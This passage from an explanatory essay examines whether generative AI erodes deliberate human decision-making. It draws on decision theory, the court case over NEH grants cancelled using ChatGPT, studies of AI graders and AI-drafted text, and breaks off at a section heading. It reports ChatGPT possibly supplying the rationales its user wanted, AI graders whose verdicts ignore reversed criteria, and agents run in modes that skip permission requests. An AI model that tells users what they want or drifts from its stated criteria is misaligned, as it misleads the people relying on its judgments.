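# Does generative AI erode deliberate human decision-making?

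## What is a deliberate decision, and which parts of it can AI take over?

In a deliberate decision, a person settles what matters, considers alternatives, weighs them and can give reasons for the result. Doctors, judges, teachers and officials make such decisions at work, and institutions generally assume that whoever signs a decision has gone through a process like this. Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text and other material on request, can now supply large parts of that process. They can propose criteria, list options, score cases and write the letter announcing the outcome. An AI-structured workflow is a work procedure in which an AI system supplies one or more of these parts.

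In such workflows, a person may approve a decision while doing little of the deciding. This is not obviously bad, since people have long handed decisions to rules, experts and committees, often with good results. Whether it is harmful depends largely on which parts of the decision AI has taken over and what the person used to contribute to them.

### Five parts of a decision

Design researchers' Question–Option–Criteria scheme splits a problem into the question to answer, the options for answering it, and the criteria for judging them. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) adapts this scheme for language-model agents. Office work adds two more parts, for a total of five: a draft or verdict, which applies the criteria to the options, and a sign-off, in which someone with the right to decide makes the result official.

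Much of the difficulty of a decision comes early, in working out what the problem involves. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail with a thunderstorm approaching. A decision tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. That is correct, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The tool gave a correct answer to a question that was too narrow. Benk and Sokol cite an older point from the decision researchers Keren and Bruine de Bruin that once somebody has laid out the structure of a problem, the choice is nearly trivial.

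### A grants officer with 40 applications

Suppose a charitable foundation has money for eight grants in community health, and one officer must choose among 40 applications.

If she works alone, she first has to decide whether the fund exists to back the strongest projects or those that would never happen otherwise, because the two aims lead to different winners. She chooses need, cost and track record as criteria. At the twelfth application she notices that "track record" shuts out every new group, so she drops it and rereads the first eleven. She also finds options beyond approving or rejecting each of the 40 applications, such as paying for half of one project or asking two neighbouring clinics to apply together. Scoring the applications makes her compare them, and writing the letters makes her find reasons for her decisions. While drafting the refusal for application 23, she sees that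 her reason applies equally to application 9, which she meant to fund. By the time she signs, she knows why every application is in or out, so signing takes no further thought.

If she uploads the files to an AI assistant and asks it to rank them for funding, she has already fixed the question as "which applications score highest?" The purpose of the fund won't come up unless she raises it.

The assistant proposes a scoring sheet with five weighted criteria. The officer reads it, finds it reasonable and perhaps changes a weight. She has judged whether the list is acceptable, which is easier than working out what matters, and nothing on the sheet shows her if a criterion is missing. The teachers in *AI-Generated Rubric Interfaces* (2026) had this problem with rubrics, the written lists of criteria they use for grading. The AI's drafts saved them effort but sometimes stressed criteria differently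 than they intended or left out things they wanted to grade.

The assistant then fills in the sheet's 200 scores and ranks the applications. Nobody has looked for options beyond the applications as submitted, so the half-grant and the joint application are never considered. Nobody has compared the cases one by one either. When the officer worked alone, she discovered through that comparison that one of her criteria was wrong.

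Finally, the AI drafts eight acceptance letters and 32 refusals, each with fluent reasons. The officer no longer has to find the reasons, only to check that they sound right. The drafts may still contain the conflict between applications 9 and 23, but she would have to look for it. Signing off is still entirely her responsibility and is now the main thing she does, but she has no ranking of her own to compare with the AI's.

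Published designs come close to this. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a person choosing on several criteria compares them in pairs to work out their weights. A prompt in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) instructs the model to name three to five criteria, weight them, score the alternatives on a scale of 1 to 9, and select the best. The person contributes the question and the list of alternatives. *QOC DAO* (2025) describes a scheme for an online organisation whose members govern it by voting. AI agents score each proposal against weighted criteria fixed beforehand, and the members see the combined recommendation and approve or reject it. According to the paper, authority and accountability stay with the community. Benk and Sokol would doubt that authority does, because they write that when a tool offers a single output to accept or dismiss,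 the AI effectively makes the choice.

What is left for the person to do also depends on the stage at which AI helps. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), people used an AI agent while auditing generative AI systems for faults. During exploration, the agent mostly suggested possibilities, which the auditors then had to pursue and assess. During evaluation and reporting, it delivered finished outputs, and the auditors' work shifted towards checking them.

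None of this makes the AI-assisted grant decisions worse. A person working alone is tired by the thirty-first application, and the teachers also thought the AI's rubrics could help them grade more consistently. It is also fair to ask whether the officer should spend a week on these applications at all, a question that has its own literature.

### Deciding how to decide

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998), in *Second-Order Decisions*, a working paper published in the journal *Ethics* the following year, start from the fact that deliberation is burdensome. People know this, and know that they may get things wrong anyway, so they look for ways to avoid deciding case by case. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit call the choice of such a way a second-order decision, for example choosing to follow a rule or to hand the matter to someone else. Benk and Sokol use the term more broadly for any decision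 about how to make a choice, which includes resolving to work through the case oneself. As a rough standard, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit propose that rational people minimise the sum of decision costs and error costs. Decision costs include time, money, anxiety, boredom and anticipated regret, while error costs depend on the number, size and kind of errors. If good decisions could be reached without decision costs, it would be best to judge every case on its merits.

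Their catalogue has eight strategies. The four below matter most for AI, and they differ in when the effort falls.

| Strategy | Effort before the choice | Effort at the time of choosing | In the grants office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | High | Low | No grants to organisations above a set income |
| Presumption | High | Low | Refuse late applications unless someone shows a strong reason |
| Small steps | Low | Low | Pay for a three-month pilot and settle the rest later |
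| Delegation | Low | High, but the delegate bears it | Ask an outside panel to choose |

High effort at both times is also possible; Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit assign that combination to Hamlet and to dysfunctional governments.

Each strategy saves effort but leads to a particular kind of mistake. A rule settles nearly everything in advance, so it covers some cases it shouldn't and misses some it should cover. A presumption is a rule that can be rebutted, which lets people act before they know whether an exception applies. Small steps keep errors reversible but leave the larger question for one's future self. Delegation works only as well as the delegate does, and it can be a way to avoid responsibility, as when one spouse leaves a child's drinking problem to the other.

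Benk and Sokol point out that following an AI recommendation is a form of delegation. Handing a decision to a colleague takes up the colleague's time, which gives people some reason to ask whether the handover is fair or worthwhile. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit allow that when the burden on the delegate is slight, delegation is a low-effort strategy for everyone involved, like taking small steps or flipping a coin. With a language model, almost any written decision can be delegated this way, so the question they ask of low-effort strategies applies here too, namely whether the saved effort comes with too many mistakes or too much unfairness.

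They add some complications that also apply to AI. A delegate may adopt its own strategy, so an officer who wanted judgment may get a points formula. The person delegating needs some means of control and can keep the delegate as an adviser. Arrangements range from consultation to full authority, and subtle cues often determine how much authority the delegate has. Choosing whether to delegate, and to whom, also takes thought. *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025) accordingly separates the decision to delegate from the use that follows it. An officer who clicks the assistant's button because it is in the toolbar has used the assistant without making that decision, though her employer may have made it for her.

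### Who controls a decision that someone else signs

Economists have a pair of terms for the gap between signing and deciding. In Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. Their model has a principal (a boss) and an agent (a subordinate) who must pick one project, or none, from several that look identical at first. With effort, each may learn what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. If the principal knows the payoffs, she picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If only the agent knows, he recommends his favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

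u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of informing herself.

The middle term represents rubber-stamping. An uninformed principal sensibly accepts the agent's proposal, because αB is better than nothing and a blind pick of her own might be much worse. If E = 0.1 and e = 0.9, she makes the choice herself 10% of the time, the agent's proposal goes through 81% of the time, and in the remaining 9% neither knows enough to act. If E rises to 0.5, the agent's share falls to 45%. She has the full formal right to overrule him in both cases, but real authority depends on who has the information. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift it to the subordinate, and both are present when forty applications are due by Friday.

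Aghion and Tirole's model fits AI only partly. In their model, giving subordinates real authority encourages them to show initiative, but software needs no such encouragement. Subordinates' interests diverge from their superiors' because of perks, careers and effort, whereas Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, traces a language model's priorities to its vendor. Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. The buyer then also depends on the choices of the company that trained the system, which it can neither see nor renegotiate. Park calls this "stacked delegation". Park deduces the claim about managers from Aghion and Tirole and related theory. The paper's own experiments measure how far models' recommendations can shift under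 pressure, and no managers took part in them.

*From Tool to Agent* (2026) compares AI systems in healthcare, finance and management by their role in decisions. The clinical systems were assistants, and overriding them was a normal part of professional practice. In finance, the system had authority over the consequential decision, and workers had to explain it to customers. The study classed a system as a "manager" if the institution expected people to follow its output and to justify any departure. When people have to justify only their disagreement, much of the real authority shifts to the system, even though everyone's formal powers stay the same.

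*Atria Dawn* (2026), a paper by the developers of an AI model, analyses 769 task records from 56 people on their own project. Of 567 decisions about methods or parameters, AI proposed the option in 64.6%, and humans made the final choice in 85.5%. The most common pattern, in which AI proposed the option and a human selected it, accounted for 55.4% of these decisions, but only 16.9% of decisions about goals and scope. The developers conclude that judgment stayed with people, and some of their figures support them, since 56.5% of the main AI outputs were substantively revised, usually by the AI after human feedback. Yet people discarded only 1.0% of those outputs, and a count of final choices measures formal authority, not whether people thought their choices through. For the median participant, agents took 11 actions per human prompt at the start of a four-week period and 28.5 at the end,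 and the developers warn that researchers could end up as reviewers who can only say "yes".

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets conditions for a sign-off to be more than that: the person approving must be able to inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override the recommendation or refer it to someone more senior. For the grants officer, this depends on practical matters such as whether she has time to open the application behind a score. Being busy is no substitute for this kind of control. In *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?*, Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec (2026) point out that students can click, respond and persist all day on a learning platform while the software determines what they study and in what order.

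### Offloading, automation bias and metacognition

Cognitive offloading means using an external aid, such as a list, a calculator or a chatbot, to reduce mental effort. Everyone does it, mostly to good effect. In *Not all cognitive offloading is equal*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that generative AI extends it from memory and arithmetic to reasoning and evaluation. They distinguish offloading the execution of thinking from offloading its governance, which is deciding what information matters and what conclusions to draw. An officer offloads execution when she has the assistant add up her scores, and governance when she lets it choose the criteria.

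Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers knew of it from aviation long before chatbots existed. Shaw and Nave's newer term, "cognitive surrender", means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition or reasoning.

Metacognition is monitoring and steering one's own thinking, including judging how likely one is to be right. The officer uses it when she notices that she has stopped taking in what she reads. She also needs it to judge whether the assistant is likely to do better than she would. Calibration is how closely her confidence in herself, or in the AI, matches how often each is right.

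### Three separate claims

The charge that AI erodes decision-making usually bundles together three claims:

- The reflection claim: with AI at hand, people think less about the case in front of them.
- The judgment claim: after working with AI, people judge less well without it.
- The delegation claim: people lose the ability to choose which decisions to hand over.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. The officer might give the refusals little thought this year and still assess applications as well as ever when the system is down. Her skill might fade, but she might know it and sensibly leave the scoring to the assistant. Or she might keep her skill and delegate badly, handing over the hard cases that she judges better than the machine does. Each claim also needs different evidence. To test the reflection claim, researchers have to observe people at work. To test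 the judgment claim, they have to switch the AI off and compare how people do with how they did before they had it, or with how others do who never had it. For the delegation claim, they have to measure whether people rely on AI more where it is better than they are.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that over 100 experts helped to prepare, discusses these matters in terms of human autonomy. It defines autonomy as self-rule, meaning that people can set goals in line with their values and act on those goals. This requires values that are one's own, the freedom to act on them, and the competence to understand and plan. On the judgment claim, the report cites a clinical study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. It also cites a randomised experiment,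 closer to the reflection claim, in which 2,784 people annotated material with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. This result does not show how the same people would judge without AI. The report describes research on AI and critical thinking as nascent, with little long-term evidence, and stresses how hard it is to tell a short-term adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change.

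They report nothing as direct on the delegation claim. A survey of 589 students and early-career workers by Zhu and colleagues gives a reason to take it seriously. People who let AI do their core thinking reported about the same immediate benefits as people who used it to prompt their own, but the first style was associated with worse self-rated independence later on. If both styles feel equally good at the time, people can't reliably tell from experience which one they have slipped into. The data are correlational and self-reported, so they cannot establish that the first style caused the decline.

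People can draw the relevant distinctions when asked. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) gave separate answers about how much work an AI should do and where authority over consequential decisions should remain. In practice, people can be less careful. Many researchers on the Atria Dawn project ran their agents in modes that skip permission requests, so that long jobs would not stall waiting for approval. By the developers' own account, convenience, rather than a deliberate choice, set the limits of the agents' authority.

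## What happens when AI supplies the criteria?

The grants officer in the earlier example accepted the assistant's scoring sheet after changing at most one weight. She can still overrule any score, but in a close contest the weights, which are set before anyone opens an application, can determine who wins.

Suppose two applicants remain for the last grant. Applicant A scores 9 out of 10 on need and 5 on feasibility, while applicant B scores 6 and 9. If need counts for 60% and feasibility for 40%, A gets 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 5 = 7.4 and B gets 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.2, so A wins. If the weights are swapped, B wins by 7.8 to 6.6.

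The two applications tie when need has a weight of four-sevenths, or about 57%. An officer who finds 60% reasonable would probably find 55% reasonable too, but at 55% the grant goes to B, even though the applications and their undisputed scores are the same. Setting the weights means choosing between a badly needed clinic that may struggle and a less needed one that will probably work. If she accepts 60/40 because it looks sensible, she has made that choice without considering it.

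An applicant who is ahead on every criterion wins under any weighting. The weights matter when applicants have different strengths, as many near the cut-off probably do. Leaving a criterion off the sheet has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero.

### The humanities grants

In 2025, US officials used a language model to apply a single criterion to more than a thousand grants. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, had already awarded these grants to scholars, museums, universities and others. In early April the government cancelled over 1,400 of them, worth more than $100 million. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, McMahon (2026), the federal judge who later ruled on the case, reconstructed the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

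An application to the NEH normally goes to a panel of peer reviewers, then to staff, then to a council of private citizens chosen for their knowledge of the humanities, and then to the agency's chair. Chairs have followed the council's advice more than 90% of the time, because they trust the peer review. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the chair has formal authority and leaves much of the real authority to people who have studied the applications. The NEH almost never took back a grant. An official with about two decades at the agency could recall only a couple of terminations, and in the examples he gave, the grantees had violated the conditions of their grants.

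In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end funding for "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) and for what the orders called gender ideology. NEH staff went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new body in the president's office, met NEH's leaders. Both men were in their twenties and had no experience of government, grant-making or judging work in the humanities.

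Fox used ChatGPT to look for DEI in grants that the staff had rated "not applicable". He pasted in each grant's short description from a spreadsheet, along with a fixed prompt that began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to reply in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation. The prompt also banned the phrases "this initiative" and "this description", according to an exhibit list from one of the plaintiffs, the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026). It contained no other instructions. Fox and Cavanaugh did not look at the applications, the reviewers' reports or the projects' websites.

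The words "at all" set the threshold almost as low as possible, so a passing connection counted as much as a project's main purpose. Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT and testified that he did not know how it understood the term. The president's orders had not defined it either, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The character limit left room to name a connection but hardly any to discuss its importance. Language models also write their answers from beginning to end, so a reply that opens with "Yes" gives the verdict before the sentence supporting it.

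ChatGPT said that a whaling museum's plan to build an "inclusive" exhibit around a whale skeleton was aligned with DEI principles. It also flagged the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of ancient Roman laws, and the digitisation of old Boston Pops concerts. Its answers were inconsistent. Rogelberg (2026), in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC*, reported that 11 of the grants concerned heating and cooling equipment and that ChatGPT flagged two of them. For one of these, it reasoned that better preservation would give "diverse audiences" more access to the museum's collection.

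McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them. This is possible but untested, and the prompt's wording alone could explain much of the pattern. ChatGPT did answer "No" for nine of the 11 heating and cooling projects.

### Reconciling the counts

Accounts of the case give several totals, which refer to different things.

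| Number of grants | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,162 | Descriptions that Fox submitted to ChatGPT |
| 1,057 | The merged "DEI" list, made up of grants flagged by ChatGPT and grants flagged by NEH staff |
| Roughly 400 | Other grants from the Biden years, which neither had flagged |
| 1,477 | All grants on the lists to cancel |
| About 40 | Biden-era grants that survived |

Rogelberg gives 1,163 grants analysed and 1,057 flagged, but the resulting 91% isn't the share to which ChatGPT answered "Yes". The American Council of Learned Societies explains that Fox reached 1,057 by marking every grant the staff had flagged as DEI and then adding the ones ChatGPT had picked out. McMahon describes the same merger, although one passage of her opinion can be read as attributing all 1,057 to a single process. The 1,163 probably includes the header row, since the entries run from row 2 to row 1,163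 of the spreadsheet.

### What ChatGPT added to a decision already under way

The officials had shown what they wanted before they used ChatGPT. Before the first meeting, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "equality" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent the NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years whose remaining money could "presumably be clawed back". McDonald understood the aim to be "a clean slate". The roughly 400 grants that nobody had linked to DEI were cancelled anyway, unless they seemed to suit the new administration's priorities.

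A more careful prompt therefore probably would not have saved many grants. The case is weak evidence that AI makes officials less reflective, because these two had shown little interest in the merits of individual grants to begin with.

ChatGPT did change the paperwork, because it supplied a reason for cancelling each grant, which a keyword search can't do. Fox put these reasons into a column headed "DEI Rationale". Writing a thousand reasons by hand would have forced somebody to look at a thousand grants, at least briefly. ChatGPT let the officials skip that step, and the whole operation took about three weeks. Cavanaugh also testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list to keep, so a "Yes" from ChatGPT counted against it.

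McDonald did read some of the reasons, but he did not know that ChatGPT had produced them. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that where the stated rationale showed no DEI component, there was no justification for cancelling the grant. He added that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice, and the termination notices went out over McDonald's name, which DOGE staff had typed in. Grantees received a standard letter about the agency's priorities and the president's agenda, without ChatGPT's reasons.

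### Whose judgment was it?

In court, the government argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination in the classifications. McMahon rejected the argument in May 2026, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. She found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had checked whether the rationales made sense, and the government could not identify any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. She compared the argument to a lawyer blaming a chatbot for invented citations in a brief.

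Fox had also endorsed some of the classifications under questioning. ChatGPT had flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre of 1873, in which many Black Americans died, because the event affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed that this made the film DEI, since it focused on one race.

The ruling makes the officials responsible for ChatGPT's classifications, but that is different from finding that they deliberated. On McMahon's account, they adopted the answers wholesale, so they are legally responsible for judgments they did not make in any ordinary sense.

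McMahon also had to decide which humans had made the decision. McDonald testified that he was "the final decider", but he could not explain why some grants had survived and others hadn't. McMahon concluded that DOGE had decided and that his signature was a "fig leaf". Congress had given power over grants to the NEH's chair, not to DOGE, so the terminations lacked legal authority. She held that they also violated the First Amendment, by penalising viewpoints and an association with the previous administration, and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. None of these holdings forbids officials to use a chatbot or rests on a statutory duty of human review.

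Congress had already given the NEH criteria. The law directs the agency to support work that reflects the culture of minority, rural and tribal communities, among others, and to give particular regard to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions. The record contains no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had read the law. Their prompt treated some of the qualities Congress had asked the agency to look for as reasons to reject a grant.

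The judge permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process*, a law firm summary, reports that she also certified a class of affected grantees and ordered the government to rescind the notices. When the ruling came out, it was unclear whether the government would appeal, according to the Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*.

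### Criteria that people discover by judging

Fox used the same wording for all 1,162 descriptions. People who judge cases themselves often find they need to change their criteria as they go, as the grants officer did with "track record".

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) describes a tool that helps software developers check the output of language models. The tool suggested criteria, and the developers graded sample outputs as good or bad. In a small study with nine practitioners, grading changed people's minds about the criteria. They added new criteria when they met mistakes they had not foreseen, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift". People need criteria in order to grade, but they also need to grade in order to find out what their criteria are. The models of that time are long out of date, but the finding is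 about the people doing the grading, and better models don't obviously remove the problem.

McDonald had a similar experience when lawyers showed him individual entries from the spreadsheet. One project aimed to digitise historical medical books with movable flaps so that readers could still operate them. ChatGPT's response was that the project promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts", which McDonald said mischaracterised the grant. He also disagreed that a project to digitise African-American newspapers was DEI. The criterion "related to DEI" may be harder to apply to individual projects than it sounds.

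But looking at cases doesn't always lead people to revise a criterion. Fox saw the Colfax entry and stood by it because the criterion was as broad as he wanted. Criteria drift helps people who are trying to work out what they value, but it doesn't protect against an aim they already hold.

When an assistant both proposes the criteria and scores the cases, criteria drift cannot occur. The officer could restore some of it by judging a sample of cases before asking for criteria and reading a few more after the scores come back.

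### The case for fixing the criteria first

Changing criteria along the way has drawbacks too. A tired officer may not go back to the applications she has already judged. She may also find that a criterion seems less important just when an applicant she likes does badly on it. Fixed criteria make both problems less likely.

The best-known evidence comes from hiring. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same job-related questions and the interviewer rates the answers on a set scale. In an unstructured one, the interviewer decides what to ask as the conversation goes along. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett et al., 2022) estimated that interview ratings correlate with later job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Interviewers who are free to follow their own judgment seem to judge worse on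 average. But the questions in a good structured interview usually come from a study of the job, so someone has already thought about what the job requires.

On this view, a good rubric records judgment that people have already exercised. Lin (2026) tested a version of this idea with AI graders in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*. Six configurations of two language models answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, then graded all the answers using rubrics that a stronger model had extracted from the official documents. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the graders for only 0.2%. With these rubrics, more expensive models gave much the same marks as cheaper ones.

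Lin then removed parts of the rubrics for 12 of the questions. Each rubric could include an official answer and criteria with score levels. Lin measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers, so 1 means the graders are interchangeable. Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 when Lin removed only the criteria, which is no real change. When Lin removed the official answer too, reliability fell to 0.628 and the marks became more generous.

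So the stored judgment seems to have been mostly in the official answer, and the list of criteria added almost nothing. This matters for the grants officer because nobody can give her an official answer about which clinic to fund. She would have only a list of criteria, and neither of Lin's two tests covered that case. Lin also used no human graders, so the experiment shows that the models agreed with one another, but not that experienced examiners would have agreed with them. The models did at least give almost full marks to the official answers and zero to blank sheets.

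An AI-written rubric also differs from a stored judgment because its user may not have thought it through in advance. A grant officer who accepts a suggested scoring sheet in two minutes saves effort later, as she would with any rule, but skips the thinking that normally goes into making one. The sheet may still be good, since a model can draw on a great deal of human writing about assessing grants, and it may well be more consistent than her own judgment, which can vary with her mood. But any judgment stored in the sheet is other people's, about other funds, and she has to find out whether it suits her fund.

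### Do AI graders follow the criteria?

Suppose the officer does think carefully about her criteria, then leaves the scoring to a model. She will naturally assume that the model bases its scores on comparing each application with those criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to check whether it does.

One study examined a common arrangement in which one language model grades whether another's responses meet a written criterion. Most of the material came from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. A simple classifier trained to predict the grader's verdict from the text of the criterion alone did better than chance, scoring above 0.8 in some tests. The result was the same for criteria for research questions outside medicine.

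This is less alarming than it may sound, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Without reading any responses, anyone could guess that more of them will fail "gives the correct starting dose" than "is written in clear English". Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further tests. In the first, they kept the criterion and swapped a response written to satisfy it for one written to violate it. The grader changed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the second, they kept the response and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's.

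The true failure rate may be lower than these figures imply. Another model wrote the test responses and the reversed criteria, and it may have made mistakes despite the researchers' checks. A response can also fail both a criterion and its opposite, in which case an unchanged verdict is correct. For example, a response that never mentions a drug fails both "recommends the drug" and "warns against the drug". Still, it is hard to explain most of the unchanged verdicts this way, particularly in the first test.

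The grader was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and much stronger ones are available now. That may be why Lin's graders look so much better, although they also had official answers for many of the questions. The two papers suggest that a rubric can make AI grading very consistent without guaranteeing that the grader is responding to the rubric's criteria. The officer could run the same check by reversing one of her criteria and seeing whether the ranking changes.

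Neither experiment had people do the judging, so neither can show whether a person who works from an AI-written rubric overlooks its omissions or notices and corrects them. To test this, researchers would have to give some evaluators an AI's criteria, let others write their own, and have both groups judge the same cases.

### Teachers who keep the standard

Interviews with teachers in Pakistan give some idea of how people divide this work when they can choose. In *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) asked 13 teachers in Punjab which parts of their job they would hand to AI. Nine accepted AI drafts or more substantial help with lesson plans. None accepted an AI draft of the learning objectives, which set out what pupils should learn. Ten would let AI format the objectives, check the wording or suggest ideas, and one kept AI out of them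 completely.

Teachers often left some decisions about a lesson to AI and made others themselves. One teacher let AI propose activities and draft their sequence but decided herself what the pupils should learn. Teachers use the objectives to judge the rest of the plan, so a teacher who also lets AI set the objectives has less to check the plan against.

Farooq and colleagues call this pattern "standard-anchored delegation". A teacher hands over part of a task when something outside the model, such as a textbook or a rubric, defines a correct result and the teacher can state and apply that standard. One teacher asked AI for a twelve-question test and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. He could tell because he had the textbook and knew the subject, and he kept using AI for tests. Another teacher, even when short of time, would let AI mark written work only if it had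 the full rubric.

Fox had no such standard. He had no definition of DEI to compare the answers with, and he had not read the applications that would have shown whether a description was misleading.

A written standard can also miss what matters most in a particular case. One teacher used AI to analyse his pupils' marks question by question, but he would not let a forecast based on those marks decide the grade of a pupil who had been in hospital, because the illness did not appear in the data. Eleven of the 13 teachers chose not to use AI to encourage or comfort pupils, where teachers judge mostly by what they know of the child.

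Some teachers didn't delegate marking to AI even when they had a standard. The quizzes had answer keys, so checking the AI's marks would have been easy. One of the six government-school teachers accepted AI drafts or more substantial help with marking the quizzes, compared with four of the five private-school teachers. Several of the government teachers refused because they expected pupils to look for signs of the teacher's own effort.

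These 13 people described what they do or would do, but nobody observed them doing it. Pakistan's schools also follow set textbooks closely, which gives teachers a firmer standard than most grant-makers have. Even a teacher with a good standard needs time to apply it. One of the government teachers had classes of 50 to 70 pupils and lost about a month of lessons to polio campaigns, elections and exam duty. He said of teachers who return to such a backlog, "We won't even consider whether the effect is negative or positive."

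## Do people still decide when the text is already written?

The grants officer's last task was to check 40 letters that an AI assistant had drafted. Many doctors now check AI-drafted replies to patients in the same way, and some police officers check AI-drafted reports. They can change every word, so they keep formal authority over the text, but how much they actually decide depends on how reading a finished draft affects them.

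### How a draft influences its reader

A draft is a default, an option that takes effect unless somebody changes it. Adding a sentence to a blank page takes effort, and so does removing one from a draft, so a doctor who doesn't much care about a sentence will tend to omit it when writing and keep it when editing. For the same reason, doctors may also keep sentences they slightly disagree with. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) quotes an eye surgeon who tells patients to wait two weeks after a cataract operation before washing their head. The AI's draft gave one week, and he left it because it was "not completely wrong".

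A draft is also an anchor, meaning that later changes stay close to it. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) asked 30 beginners to produce audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. One noticed that the AI draft for a clip from the film *Tangled* had left out a character hiding, and added it. But the new sentence still called Rapunzel "the woman", as the draft did.

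People may even trust a draft over their own knowledge. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), professional journalists edited AI scripts for short news videos. One journalist left in a line about "training my own railings", a phrase they had never heard, and later explained, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." Four of the six major errors in the journalists' scripts came from the AI.

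Finally, a draft influences which explanations a doctor considers. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who wrote to her doctor about constant nausea. The AI drafted a reply saying that the medication might require some changes to her diet. The physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A doctor who starts from the draft will probably check the advice about diet, may well find it reasonable, and may never think of pregnancy.

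### Why omissions are harder to spot than false statements

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, which are on the page for someone to check. In legal drafting, for example, a lawyer can look up a suspicious citation but gets no such prompt about a precedent that the AI missed. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was meant to do. This is a little too strong, since a reader who knows the subject may notice a gap, but that reader has to supply the missing item from memory or go back to the source.

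An experiment by Do and colleagues gives some idea of the size of the effect. A cooking video displayed an instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder, and both of the AI-drafted descriptions they tested left it out. Fourteen of the 16 people who wrote their descriptions from scratch included the instruction, compared with five of the eight who edited the better draft and one of the six who edited the worse one. With groups this small, the gap between those who wrote from scratch and those who edited the better draft could be due to chance. The result for the worse draft is harder to attribute to chance.

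Editors can also leave false statements in place. One draft for an origami video included an instruction to turn the paper 45 degrees, but the video showed a 90-degree turn. Only one of 13 editors corrected the error, though all of them could have replayed the video.

However, people may leave out the same information when they write without an AI draft. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports that 50 AI drafts contained six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors removed the invention, and the least experienced one left it in. The same doctors had also written 36 notes without AI for the six cases with omissions, and 21 of those notes left out the same item as the AI draft. To judge whether a draft caused an omission, one therefore needs to know what people leave out without it.

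### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

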